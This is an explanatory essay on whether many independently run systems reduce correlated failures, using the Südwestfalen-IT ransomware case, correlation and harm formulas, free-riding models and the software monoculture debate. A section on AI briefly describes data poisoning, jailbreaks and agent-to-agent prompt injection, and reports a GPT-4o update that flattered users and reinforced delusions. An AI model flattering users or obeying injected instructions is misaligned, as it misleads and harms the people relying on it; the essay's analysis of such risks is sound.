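# Many Independently Run Systems as a Defense Against Correlated AI Failures

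## What does it mean to run many different systems independently?

Running many independent systems is one proposed defense against failures that affect many organizations at once. Organizations that rely on the same software, equipment or AI model share its flaws, so one defect or attack can stop all of them. If each organization runs its own system, and those systems differ, the same event should affect fewer of them. The alternative is a central body that runs one common system for everyone, usually with more money and skilled staff than any member would have alone.

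Suppose 100 towns need computers to pay benefits, register marriages and issue driving licences. If they all buy these services from one provider, with one network and one team of administrators, an attacker who gets into that network can stop work in all 100 town halls at once. If each town instead buys its own equipment, hires its own staff and decides for itself when to update, an attacker who gets into one town's computers stops work only in that town hall, as long as nothing links the towns and the same attack fails on the others. But each town then has to do the provider's job itself, and in a small town that job may fall to one employee with other duties.

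A system close to the central arrangement failed in western Germany in 2023. Südwestfalen-IT, a provider that 72 municipalities, cities and districts own jointly, discovered a ransomware attack during the night of October 29. Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that attackers can demand money to restore it. Schmidt, Mahula and Crompvoets (2025), in *Lessons Learned for Local Cybersecurity*, report that the attack disrupted public services for more than 1.6 million people over several months. Town halls lost telephone and mail, and could not pay social benefits or marry couples. The provider announced a return to normal after eleven months, according to heise online's *After cyber attack*.

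Schmidt and colleagues interviewed only two officials, both members of the provider's own assembly. They recognized that pooling had created a "cluster risk", but still concluded that small towns should pool more, under stricter central rules, because they lack the money and staff to manage alone. Their testimony explains why towns accept the risk, but doesn't establish which arrangement is safer.

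### Administration, technology and connection

Here, an operator is an organization that runs its own systems and decides how to set up, update and repair them. Three properties of a group of systems are easy to confuse. Administrative decentralization means that many operators each control their own systems, with no central body in charge. Technical heterogeneity means that operators use different software, equipment, AI models or settings. Connection means that data, commands or logins can pass from one system to another. Each property can change while the other two stay the same.

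"Decentralized" can describe several properties, so writers on the subject often switch between them. Nottingham, in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, uses "centralization" only for control: one entity, or a few, can exclusively observe, capture, control or profit from some function of the Internet. A machine whose breakdown stops everything is a separate and better understood problem. Engineers solve it by spreading the work over several machines, but one company can own them all. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes a similar distinction in a 2017 essay available as FEE's *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*. He asks how many computers a system has, how many people or organizations control them, and whether both halves would keep working if someone cut the system in two. Even with all three answers, we would not know whether the computers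 all run the same program.

Crossing administration with technology gives four combinations.

| | Same technology | Differing technology |
|---|---|---|
| One administrator | A cloud provider that runs its data centers on one codebase | One company that runs several operating systems |
| Many administrators | Many water utilities that each run the same model of controller | The networks that make up the Internet |

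Having many machines gives little protection if they share the same weaknesses. Large cloud providers keep spare machines for every component, but Nottingham points out that they generally depend on a single codebase, a narrow choice of hardware, one set of controls over all their machines and uniform administrative practice, any of which could cause a widespread failure. A single administrator can avoid some of these shared dependencies by mixing technologies, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes in its catalog of security controls. The control's text, which appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-29 Mappings*, recommends diversity to protect against shared failures, including those that arrive through a supplier, but warns that the extra complexity can lead to mistakes and unauthorized configurations.

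The utilities in the table have the opposite problem. Each has its own manager, budget and passwords, but they all use the same controller, the small industrial computer that starts pumps and opens valves. This is a monoculture, in which many systems rely on one product or component and so share its flaws. A monoculture can exist without any central body. Blockchains can have the same weakness. Thousands of people may keep copies of one ledger on their own computers, but if they all run the same program, a bug in it affects every copy.

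Technical heterogeneity also comes in degrees. The Internet's networks have different owners and equipment, but they must follow the same protocols to exchange data. In his 2018 essay *A Rubicon*, the security researcher Geer warns against counting only products. His example is KRACK, a weakness in the common Wi-Fi security standard itself, which therefore appeared in devices from competing manufacturers. Two operators with different brands of router may share some flaws but not others.

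Systems in any of the table's four cells may be connected to one another. When ransomware struck Südwestfalen-IT, the company restricted access to its infrastructure for more than 70 municipalities to keep the malware from spreading, according to The Record's *Massive ransomware attack hinders services in 70 German municipalities*. The town halls could not keep working once disconnected, because they depended on the provider for the service itself. A town with its own servers could have disconnected from the provider and kept working. The provider had also neglected to segment its network, which means dividing it into parts with barriers between them. Segmentation limits how far an intruder can move, even under a single administrator.

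### How failures become correlated

Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if each operator failed independently. Suppose two towns each have a 1 in 100 chance of an outage in a given month. If the outages are independent, the chance that both towns have one in the same month is 1 in 10,000. If every outage comes from a program that both towns use, the chance is 1 in 100. Each town's own record looks the same in both cases, so neither town can detect the correlation from its record alone.

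Independence is close to the best that operators can hope for. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026), drawing on earlier research, notes that cyber incidents at different firms are either positively correlated or uncorrelated. A negative correlation, in which one firm's failure makes another's less likely, is rare and hard to justify in practice.

A shared flaw is the simplest cause of correlated failure. The European aviation safety agency's *What is a vulnerability* defines a vulnerability as a flaw or mistake in a computer-based system, or the result of an intended feature, that gives an attacker a way in. The UK government's *Implementing a vulnerability management process* adds user error as a source. Some vulnerabilities are therefore in the product itself and reach every customer, while others come from how one operator set it up. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) links the first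 kind to market share, because a working attack on a widely used component simultaneously exposes every organization that runs it. Geer and others had described this danger in a 2003 report on Microsoft's dominance.

Spare copies of a program do not protect against a flaw they all share. A spare pump helps because two pumps rarely wear out on the same day, but a second copy of a vulnerable program gives an attacker a second target. Geer concludes that redundancy protects against random faults but makes matters worse against intelligent opponents, and that defending against them requires different mechanisms that do the same job.

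Operators usually fix a vulnerability with a patch, a change to installed software that corrects a fault or adds a function. NIST's *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* explains that speed matters because attackers sometimes exploit a vulnerability before the software's users know about it (a zero-day attack), and more attackers are likely to develop ways to use it once it becomes public. Operators still delay, because they need to test the patch, wait for a scheduled shutdown or deal with something more urgent first.

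A patch can also cause the failure. When NIST revised its control catalog in August 2025, it described the tradeoff between releasing patches quickly, which gives attackers less time, and testing them thoroughly, which lowers the risk that a patch itself disrupts operations. A central administrator who can repair 100 towns' systems in an afternoon can break them all just as quickly with a faulty update. If separate operators update on different days, the later ones can learn from the first, but some of them stay exposed for longer.

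A flaw in copied code can spread more widely than its fix. *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (2026) describes software libraries that connect applications to an AI model that judges whether an operation is safe. If the model gives no answer, a badly written library may report a low risk score, and every application that relies on the score then allows the operation. Applications that import the library can receive the fix in an update, but those whose developers pasted in a code example may keep the flaw indefinitely.

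Operators that are otherwise separate may also depend on a shared component, such as a supplier or a login service. If 100 towns run their own servers but their staff all sign in through one outside service, an outage at that service locks everyone out, and an intruder there may be able to enter every town's servers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI, puts the combined share of cloud computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google at roughly 60 percent. An operator may also depend on a supplier indirectly, through its own suppliers. Separate operators can also differ in size, so an attack on a few large ones can affect much of a network. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) summarizes research which found that an attack on the five most active banks in the US wholesale payment system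 would affect about a third of the network by value.

A single attacker can make several operators fail at once, even if they have little in common. Separation makes attacking all of them more expensive if each target needs its own effort. In the FEE essay, Buterin supposes that a building worth $10 million costs $100,000 to destroy and one worth $1 million costs $30,000. Destroying ten small buildings would then cost $300,000, three times as much as destroying the large one. The figures are only illustrative, and the argument assumes that the attacker pays separately for each building. If ten operators all run the same program, the attacker can repeat a working attack with very little extra effort.

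Failures can also spread from one system to another. The standard example is NotPetya, a destructive piece of malware from 2017. Later research traced how its damage passed from firm to firm along supply chains. Spread requires a path between systems, but two unconnected towns can still fail on the same day because they bought the same flawed product. Disconnecting the towns addresses the risk of spread, while buying different products addresses the risk of a shared flaw. Geer compares stopping a cascade to stopping a forest fire, which requires cleared ground ahead of the fire.

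### Three kinds of AI failure

Many current AI services are built on a foundation model. Hammond and colleagues, in a passage that appears in PromptRiskDB's *Homogeneity and correlated failures*, describe this as a large model that developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to many uses. Only well-funded organizations can afford to train the most advanced ones. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80 percent of deployments. AI can be involved in correlated failures in three ways, which call for different defenses.

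People can use AI to attack ordinary systems, even when the victim doesn't use AI. In April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser without human direction. A town that avoids the most popular operating system to avoid the most common attacks has to consider that such a tool also works on less popular ones.

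A widely used model can also make errors without an attacker. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable and withdrew the change a week later, after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. Everyone who relied on the updated model was exposed to the same fault at the same time. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many institutions make decisions with the same model, or with models that decide alike. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* observes that shared errors are hard to notice because several AI agents that share a mistake look exactly like agents that agree.

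Sources disagree about how much changing suppliers helps. Trout and colleagues note that each provider keeps several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers have a second provider ready to take over. This protects well against outages but less well against wrong answers, because developers switch providers only when they notice something is wrong. The blogger prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, argues that rival laboratories use similar designs, overlapping training data and mostly the same Nvidia chips, so apparently independent government systems could misread a situation in the same way. The essay supports this with an invented diplomatic crisis and no measurements, so it does not show how often such shared errors occur.

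Finally, someone can attack the model itself. Data poisoning plants harmful material in a model's training data. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, and a universal jailbreak works on many models. Prompt injection hides instructions in a web page or message that an AI agent will read, and researchers have built versions that spread from agent to agent. As of July 2026, Trout and colleagues knew only of demonstrations of such attacks across the whole technology, none of which had lasted or caused a major loss. They attribute this partly to developers rebuilding much of the technology every few months, which removes old weaknesses.

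Systems that are run separately may not be independent if AI writes their software. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that if one or a few AI systems write a growing share of the world's code, the same coding patterns will appear in programs that seem unrelated. A hundred towns could each commission their own benefits system and get the same mistake in all of them. The paper also suggests that instructing the AI to vary its output might be enough to reverse the effect.

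### Two claims to test

The argument for having many operators is that independence limits the size of a failure. This is plausible where operators share few flaws, suppliers and connections, but much less so where they run the same product under separate management. Nottingham cautions that although decentralized systems withstand some kinds of failure better, they may react more slowly to a problem that affects everyone and may contain more vulnerabilities in total.

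The case for a central body rests on the claim that small operators have a higher individual failure rate, meaning the chance that a given operator fails in a stated period, whatever happens to the others. This is plausible because small towns have less money and fewer specialists, but the evidence from Germany is mixed. *Informationssicherheit in Kommunen*, a German publication on municipal information security, cites the federal cybersecurity office's finding for 2023 that ransomware struck local governments disproportionately often and that their size made no difference. Victims ranged from a community of 2,800 people to large cities. Scale did not guarantee good practice at Südwestfalen-IT either. Schmidt and colleagues describe the attack there as a zero-day, which even careful administrators might have missed, but heise online's *After cyberattack* attributes it to a weak password,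 a login without a second check and a poorly maintained remote-access device.

Both claims can be true at once. Suppose that systems run by individual towns fail three times as often as the central provider's would, but one at a time. Over the years, the towns would have three times as many town-hall outages in total, but would almost never lose all 100 town halls on the same day.

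## When does splitting one system into many reduce the damage?

Suppose a central system serves 100 towns and has a 2% chance of failing in any given year. When it fails, the town halls in all 100 towns stop work. That averages two towns per year, but the failures all fall in about two years out of 100.

If each town instead has its own system with the same 2% failure rate, and the towns fail independently, the average is still two failures a year (100 × 0.02). The chance that all 100 systems get through a year without failing is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13.3%, so the chance that at least one fails is 86.7%. But ten or more towns fail in the same year only about once in 29,000 years, and the chance that all 100 fail is negligible.

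Splitting the system has replaced a rare disaster with frequent small outages, but the same number of town halls lose service over the long run.

### Correlation and the effective number of systems

The average is the same in both arrangements, but the variance is very different. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Count a town as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, and write p for its individual failure rate. One town's variance is then p(1−p), and the variances of n towns add up to np(1−p). If failures are correlated, every pair of towns adds something more. Each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs contributes ρp(1−p), where ρ is the failure correlation, assumed here to be the same for every pair. The total is:

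variance of the number down = np(1−p) × (1 + (n−1)ρ)

If the towns are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is 1.96, so the typical deviation from the average is 1.4 towns. If ρ is 1, the variance is 196 and the typical deviation is 14 towns. In that case, either all 100 separate systems fail or none do, just as with the central system.

Intermediate values of ρ are easier to understand by looking at two towns. If one is down, the chance that the other is down in the same year is p + (1−p)ρ. This is 2% if failures are independent, 11.8% at ρ = 0.1 and 31.4% at ρ = 0.3.

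Dividing the number of towns by the last factor in the variance formula gives the effective number of independent systems:

effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

With 100 operators and ρ = 0.1, the share of towns that are down varies from year to year about as much as it would with nine fully independent operators. At ρ = 0.3, it varies about as much as it would with three.

The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many operators there are. A region of 1,000 towns with ρ = 0.1 counts as 9.9 systems, barely more than the original 100 towns did. Halving the correlation among those 100 towns would make them count as 17. A region that already has many operators therefore gains more from making them differ than from adding more.

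The formula comes from survey statistics, where interviewing ten members of one family yields less information than interviewing ten strangers. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain why asking a language model the same question many times and taking the most common answer soon stops helping. On a set of mathematics problems, 32 attempts by the same model had already reached 96 to 98% of the ceiling. Using different models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine AI judges from seven model families counted as about 2.2 independent ones.

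*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* models how much money a firm must hold in reserve to cover recoverable losses from its AI agents at a 99% confidence level. A firm with one agent must hold $2,245. With 256 independent agents, losses average out and the reserve falls to $153 per agent. If the agents share a base model, the reserve per agent stays about five times higher than $153. These figures come from assumptions about how the agents fail, not measurements, but they show how much a shared component can reduce the benefit of using many agents.

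Unequal size has a similar effect, even without correlation. Suppose one city has half of the region's residents and 99 equal towns share the other half. In terms of how many people lose service, these 100 independent operators count as only about four equal-sized ones, because so much depends on the city.

### How fast does harm grow?

The simplest assumption is that harm is proportional to the number of towns down, so only the average number matters. That average is np, the number of towns times each town's chance of going down, whatever the correlation. The central system and the 100 separate ones therefore tie at two towns a year, and having different software in each town doesn't help. Any rise in the separate systems' failure rate makes decentralization worse. If they fail at 2.1% instead of 2%, for example, the average rises to 2.1 towns.

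Harm may well grow faster than that. When one town hall is down, its neighbors can lend staff and computers, and the region's few data recovery specialists can all work on the same case. When 100 are down, the neighbors have none to spare and the specialists must split their time among 100 cases. A common model has harm grow with the square of the number of towns down, so one town counts as 1, ten towns as 100, and all 100 towns as 10,000.

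The central system's expected harm is easy to find, because it has a 2% chance of causing 10,000 units: 0.02 × 10,000 = 200. For separate systems, the average of a squared number equals its variance plus the square of its average. If q is the individual failure rate of the small operators, their expected harm is:

100q(1−q) × (1 + 99ρ) + 10,000q²

With independent failures and q = 2%, this comes to 1.96 + 4 = 5.96, about a thirty-fourth of the central system's 200. That leaves a wide margin for small operators to be worse at their job. To find where the margin ends, set the expression equal to 200 and solve for q. With ρ = 0, the equation is

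9,900q² + 100q − 200 = 0

and its positive solution is q = 13.7%. At ρ = 0.3 the factor in brackets is 30.7, and the equation becomes

6,930q² + 3,070q − 200 = 0

which gives q = 5.8%. The same calculation for ρ = 0.1 gives 10.1%. If ρ = 1, the solution is 2%, so the small operators have no margin left.

Splitting thus reduces expected harm even if small operators fail almost seven times as often as the central provider, as long as their failures are independent. At ρ = 0.3, the limit is less than three times as often. We supposed earlier that the towns' own systems fail three times as often as the provider's, or 6% a year here. Their expected harm is then 42 if they fail independently, which is far below the provider's, but 209 at ρ = 0.3, which is slightly above it.

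At the break-even rate of 13.7%, almost 14 independent towns go down in an average year, compared with two under the central system. An official who accepts that rate is accepting nearly seven times as many outages to avoid the rare year when every town goes down at once. Whether residents would agree depends on their values. The 13.7% figure also assumes that harm grows with the square of the number of towns that are down. If harm grows with the power of 1.5 instead, the break-even rate for independent towns drops to about 7%. Harm may even grow more slowly than the number of towns, for example if engineers need weeks to diagnose the first failure but can then repair 99 identical ones in a day. In that case one large failure is better than many small ones, and the central system is better even at equal failure rates.

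Brief outages make the case for independence considerably stronger, provided that harm does grow with the square of the number of towns down at once. The calculation treats all failures in the same year as simultaneous, which suits an outage like the one at Südwestfalen-IT, where recovery took eleven months. If outages last about a month, only towns that are down in the same month compete for help. The central system's 2% chance of failure a year is 0.17% a month, and independent towns break even at 3.6% a month, which gives each town about a 36% chance of at least one outage in a year.

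*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011), written after the global financial crisis, describes a version of this problem in banking. The arrangement that makes each institution safest may differ from the one that makes the system safest, and a regulator has to decide how much of one kind of safety to give up for the other. Unlike the regulator, a town council that joins a central provider to lower its own failure rate has little reason to consider what a joint failure would do to the other 99.

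### How many parts have to work?

So far, each additional town that fails has added to the harm. Other losses depend on whether enough parts are still working. In a weakest-link system, the failure of any one part causes the whole loss. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares this to a city wall of uneven height, which protects the city only as well as its lowest point does. Economists call the opposite extreme "best shot", where the city has several walls and only the highest one matters. Many real systems are in between and need some minimum number of working parts.

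The table gives the individual failure rate at which 100 independent towns do exactly as well as a central system that fails at 2%.

| What determines the loss | Break-even failure rate for independent towns |
|---|---|
| Any one town failing causes the whole loss | 0.02% |
| Loss is proportional to the number down | 2% |
| Whole loss occurs if fewer than 90 towns work | 5.4% |
| Loss grows with the square of the number down | 13.7% |
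| Whole loss occurs only if every town fails | 96% |

In the first row, a weakest-link system, all 100 towns must survive, so (1−q)¹⁰⁰ must equal 0.98 and each operator must be a hundred times more reliable than the central provider. In the last row, one survivor is enough, so q¹⁰⁰ must equal 0.02 and each operator can fail nearly every year. The structure of the loss therefore matters more than any plausible estimate of how reliable small operators are.

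Theft of shared data is a weakest-link case. If each of 100 town halls can look up any resident in a shared regional register, a thief who gets into one can copy the whole register, and the other 99 cannot undo the theft. With separate systems that each have a 2% chance of a break-in per year, the yearly chance of such a theft is 86.7%, compared with 2% for a central system. Using different software in each town increases the risk because it gives a thief more distinct ways in.

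This result depends on how the data are stored. If each town stores only its own residents' records and cannot read anyone else's, a break-in exposes one town's records, and the total loss is roughly proportional to the number of towns breached. Splitting administration among 100 towns without also dividing the data gives an attacker 100 ways to reach everyone's records.

Loss of service can have the opposite structure, where service stops only if every system fails. The Internet's root servers, which hold the top level of its directory of names, all give the same answers, so a computer that gets no reply from one can query another. RSSAC (2016), the committee that advises on these servers, concluded that losing any single one would cause no immediate stability problem. Few municipal services work this way. A neighboring town might be able to marry a couple or renew a driving licence, but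 it could not pay benefits for 99 other towns. For most services, it is more accurate to assume that some minimum number of systems must keep working than that one is enough.

An operator often faces both structures at once. Keeping copies of a register in ten towns makes the region much less likely to lose access to it, but it also gives a thief ten places to steal it from. A region can reasonably decentralize the service that has to stay up while keeping the most sensitive data in one well-guarded place, or not collecting it at all.

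Correlation makes a complete failure more likely, which is dangerous if the system needs only one survivor. In a weakest-link system, correlation helps, because failures that would happen anyway do less damage if they happen in the same year. At ρ = 1, the chance that at least one of the 100 towns fails falls back to 2%.

Between the extremes, ρ alone is not enough to work out the chance of a loss. Consider two regions whose towns all have a failure rate of 2% and a correlation of 0.1:

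- In one region, a shared flaw takes down all 100 towns about once in 490 years. Otherwise the towns fail independently, at 1.8% a year. At least one town fails in 84% of years.
- In the other, some years are more dangerous than others for everyone. Each year has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1), and the towns fail independently at that rate. At least one town fails in only 37% of years, and all 100 fail together less than once in a trillion years.

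The two regions have the same variance, the same effective number and the same expected harm under the square rule. But a thief looking for one open door would do better in the first, and so would an attacker who wants to stop everything at once. Yu and colleagues use the second pattern, known as the beta-binomial model, for repeated answers from one AI model. This pattern fits a general rise in attacks better than it fits a single faulty update sent to everyone.

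### Who does too little?

The failure rates above were taken as given, but operators partly choose them by deciding how much to spend on protection. If some of the benefit goes to others, an operator may free ride, relying on others' efforts instead of making its own. Varian's model shows that the structure of the loss determines who free rides. Each participant chooses a level of effort, pays for it, and gains if the whole system works. In different versions of the model, the system's reliability depends on the sum of the efforts, the smallest effort or the largest.

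Suppose three towns would spend 10, 6 and 2 hours a week on security if each were alone. In a weakest-link system, all three spend 2 hours. The town that cares least, or finds the work most burdensome, sets the level. The other two do no more than that because the extra effort would be wasted, not because they are free riding.

If the sum of efforts matters, the town willing to spend 10 hours does all the work and the other two do none, because 10 hours is more than either of them wanted. Varian finds the same result for best shot, where only the largest effort counts. The town that does the work also does too little for the region as a whole, since it ignores the benefit to its neighbors. It may also be the wrong town for the job, because the town with the most to lose isn't always the one that can do the work most easily.

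A required minimum gives towns a different temptation. If the region needs only 90 working towns, the ten most careless do the region no harm, and every town would like to be one of those ten. If more than ten are careless as a result, the region falls below the minimum.

In Varian's model, adding participants makes a system more reliable if it depends on the sum of their efforts, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can do the work cheaply. Adding them makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the group is also more likely to include someone for whom the work is very expensive. If all participants are identical, however, a weakest-link system has no underinvestment, no matter how many there are. Underinvestment there comes from differences between participants, so helping the poorest of the 100 towns does more good than asking all of them to try harder.

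*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to his earlier paper on these structures, adds a reason why richer towns might pay for that help. In a two-person weakest-link system, effort settles at the highest level the less willing person would choose. The efficient level is usually higher, between what the two would want. A richer town may therefore gain more from its neighbor's extra protection than the protection costs, and would do better to pay for it than to strengthen its own system further.

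*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the least free riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games, as the theory predicts. The participants moved in turn, which makes cooperation easier. In Varian's analysis, a weakest-link game has many possible outcomes if everyone chooses at once, including one where nobody makes any effort because nobody expects the others to. If players move in turn, only the best of these outcomes remains. Towns that publish their security plans before their neighbors decide would be closer to moving in turn than towns that keep their plans secret.

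Free riding can also cancel the benefit of redundancy. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, considers an organization that assigns two employees to a task that either could complete alone. Each may work less hard because the other is there, which can make the pair less reliable than one person with sole responsibility. The 96% in the table depends on operators continuing to try even though they know one surviving system is enough.

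The right remedy also depends on how the participants' efforts combine. Where the sum of efforts counts, Varian shows that it is enough to fine the participant who can prevent failure at the lowest cost an amount equal to the others' losses. In a weakest-link system, the law has to set a standard of care and charge only those who fall below it, because making someone pay for every failure does not generally produce the right effort. For towns that share a register, this suggests a minimum security standard for access, with a penalty for towns that don't meet it.

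All of this applies only to the extent that towns share the loss. A town whose outage hurts only its own residents has every reason to prevent it, so if it doesn't, the cause is more likely to be a lack of money or skill than free riding.

Varian adds an attacker who spends effort to make the system fail. If protection costs the defender less than the attack costs the attacker, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up. Otherwise the defender has to do everything possible and still faces attacks. If the towns run identical systems, the attacker weighs the cost of one method against the value of 100 town halls, while each town weighs the cost of defense against the loss of one.

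### What would have to be measured?

Applying the model to real organizations would require the individual failure rates of small operators and of central providers, measured over the same period and with the same definition of failure. Security breach rates exist for some sectors, but a breach may expose one mailbox or shut down a whole city's services, and the rates used in the model must distinguish between the two.

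The correlation is harder to estimate. Bohme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, distinguish the correlation between computers inside the same firm from the correlation between firms. A dishonest employee can damage many systems in one firm without affecting any other, so insider attacks have a high correlation within firms and a low one between them. Worms that exploit a popular operating system can spread from firm to firm. The formulas above should use only the correlation between operators, which has to be estimated separately for each type of threat.

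Bohme and Kataria made rough estimates from a network of decoy computers that recorded attacks in many places. Such data show whether attackers are busy everywhere at once, but not whether the attacks would have succeeded against real operators with different software and habits, which is what ρ describes here. Insurers have a direct financial interest in these numbers but don't have them either. The review *cyberinsurance pricing models* calls the level of empirical support for their methods "egregiously low".

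It can be hard to tell even whether a server was available. SIDN Labs' *RSSAC047 Implementation study* examined the software that monitors the root servers and found signs that many of the reported timeouts came from the monitoring points and network paths rather than the servers. After allowing for this, the root server system met its availability target on all but one occasion. Such faults can distort an estimate of correlation, because a broken monitoring point may record several healthy operators as down at the same moment.

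Estimating the harm curve requires separate evidence. Researchers could compare towns that were hit alone with towns that were hit at the same time as many others, measuring how long they took to recover and how much help they received from neighbors. They would also need to record which data each operator could access, since that determines whether a theft is a weakest-link loss.

Even with better records, failure rates are hard to estimate when failures are rare. A central provider with a 2% annual failure rate has an 82% chance of going ten years without a failure, and one with a 5% rate has a 60% chance, so ten years without a failure is weak evidence of which rate is correct. The separate towns provide far more data on individual failures, about 20 in ten years, but not on joint failures, which matter most. In the region where a shared flaw strikes once in 490 years on average, there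 is a 98% chance that ten years of records would contain no such event and the towns would look independent. Estimates of ρ therefore have to rely partly on indirect evidence, such as which products the operators share and whether the same attack works against more than one operator.

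## Does using different software stop one attack from reaching everyone?

In the much-debated paper *CyberInsecurity*, seven security experts argued against depending on one company's software (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). They focused on Microsoft, whose Windows made up 94% of consumer operating system sales in the United States in 2002. They described two ways an attack could threaten a whole society. It could hit a unique and indispensable target, such as the computers that handle emergency calls, but a country has few of these and can concentrate its money and experts on them. Or it could cascade, with each infected computer attacking others. Cascades run mostly through the computers of ordinary users, who have little training, and there are too many of these computers to guard one by one.

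Several worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, had recently spread fast because nearly every computer they reached had the same vulnerabilities. Nimda could get in through any of five. Slammer needed only one, which Microsoft had patched six months earlier. The security firm mi2g put the damage from another worm, SoBig, at nearly $30 billion. Patching didn't keep up, as Microsoft was issuing a mandatory patch about every six days. Many home users didn't know how to install patches, and operators of critical infrastructure were reluctant to change a working system.

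A worm spreads faster when more computers run the software it attacks. In a simple model, each infected computer tries s random addresses per second, and a share v of all addresses belongs to vulnerable computers. At first, each infected computer infects about s × v others per second. If half of the vulnerable computers switch to software that the worm can't attack, v halves and the outbreak takes twice as long to double in size. The worm also becomes easier to stop, because it dies out once s × v × T falls below 1, where T is the average number of seconds before an infected computer is cleaned by its owner.

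Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or a government. They also wanted Microsoft to publish the technical details that competing products need to work with its own. Geer, who worked for a security company that did business with Microsoft, was out of a job the next day, according to InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*. He told the site that a monoculture of Linux, the free alternative to Windows, would be just as bad.

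### Is a second system worth its cost?

Fisher (2004), in *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*, reports a debate in which Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, cited the Slammer worm to argue against Geer. Slammer had infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the Internet, yet its traffic slowed the whole network. Charney said that if so few machines could do that, protection through diversity would require millions of varieties of operating system, not two.

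Charney was right that a 50% cap would not have stopped Slammer. In the model above, v was already small and s was enormous, so halving v would only have given people a few more minutes to respond. But congestion affects everyone on a network, whatever software they use, so Slammer's traffic provides little evidence about whether an attack that takes over one town's computers would also take over its neighbor's.

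Other critics objected to the cost. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Aucsmith replied to Geer that organizations standardize to save on purchasing, operation and maintenance, and that airlines don't fly as many types of aircraft as they can just to guard against a design defect grounding one type. Michael Gartenberg, an analyst quoted by InternetNews, said that a business with several operating systems has to deal with the security problems of each.

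Schneier, one of the seven experts, later came to agree with much of this. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he argued that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by administrators with less expertise.

These objections are strong against a single organization that runs two systems side by side. They are weaker if each of 100 towns runs only one system, with half on one product and half on another, because no town has to learn both. In Aucsmith's own comparison, likewise, an airline saves money by using one type of aircraft, and a defect that grounds its fleet leaves other airlines flying. However, a technician who knows one product can't easily help towns that use the other, and each product's specialists have fewer customers. None of these critics measured how much these drawbacks reduce security.

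Schneier also wrote that two variants are little better than one, since biological diversity comes from hundreds of varieties or millions of genomes. We can check this with the earlier assumption that harm grows with the square of the number of towns down. Suppose an attack on any given product succeeds in 2% of years and takes down every town that uses it, and that attacks on different products succeed independently. If the towns divide equally among k products, the expected harm is:

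196/k + 4

Expected yearly harm is 200 with one product, 102 with two, 53 with four and 6 with a hundred. The second product removes about as much harm as the next 98 combined. It also cuts the chance of losing all 100 towns in the same year from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2,500. Splitting expertise between two products would cancel the gain only if it raised each product's failure rate from 2% to about 3.9%. Adding products doesn't reduce expected harm if harm is proportional to the number of towns down.

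Schneier's claim is more convincing when the attacker is determined to reach every town. That attacker needs two working attacks instead of one, which is a modest obstacle for a well-funded group, and it may shrink as AI makes each attack easier to find.

He also argued that a diverse network is less secure because an attacker can choose its weakest component. He is right when one break-in exposes everything, as with the shared register of residents. With two products, the yearly chance that at least one lets a thief in rises from 2% to almost 4%. His argument doesn't apply to unconnected towns that each provide their own services, because a flaw in one town's product leaves the other towns running.

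Schneier's remaining objection was that computers with the same operating system already differ. The Storm worm infected between 1 million and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, at most about 1%, because the rest had different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and patches. This weakens the case for buying a second product but supports separate administration, since the differences arise partly because different people run the machines. A central provider would normally remove many of these differences. They give little protection against a faulty update from a trusted supplier, such as the one CrowdStrike sent out in 2024.

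### Do independently written programs fail independently?

The calculation with k products assumed that different products fail independently. Engineers had made the same assumption about N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions on each input and accepts the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently and rarely, a majority will almost never be wrong on the same input.

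In 1986, Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and could not discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and 27 did. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

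Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed.

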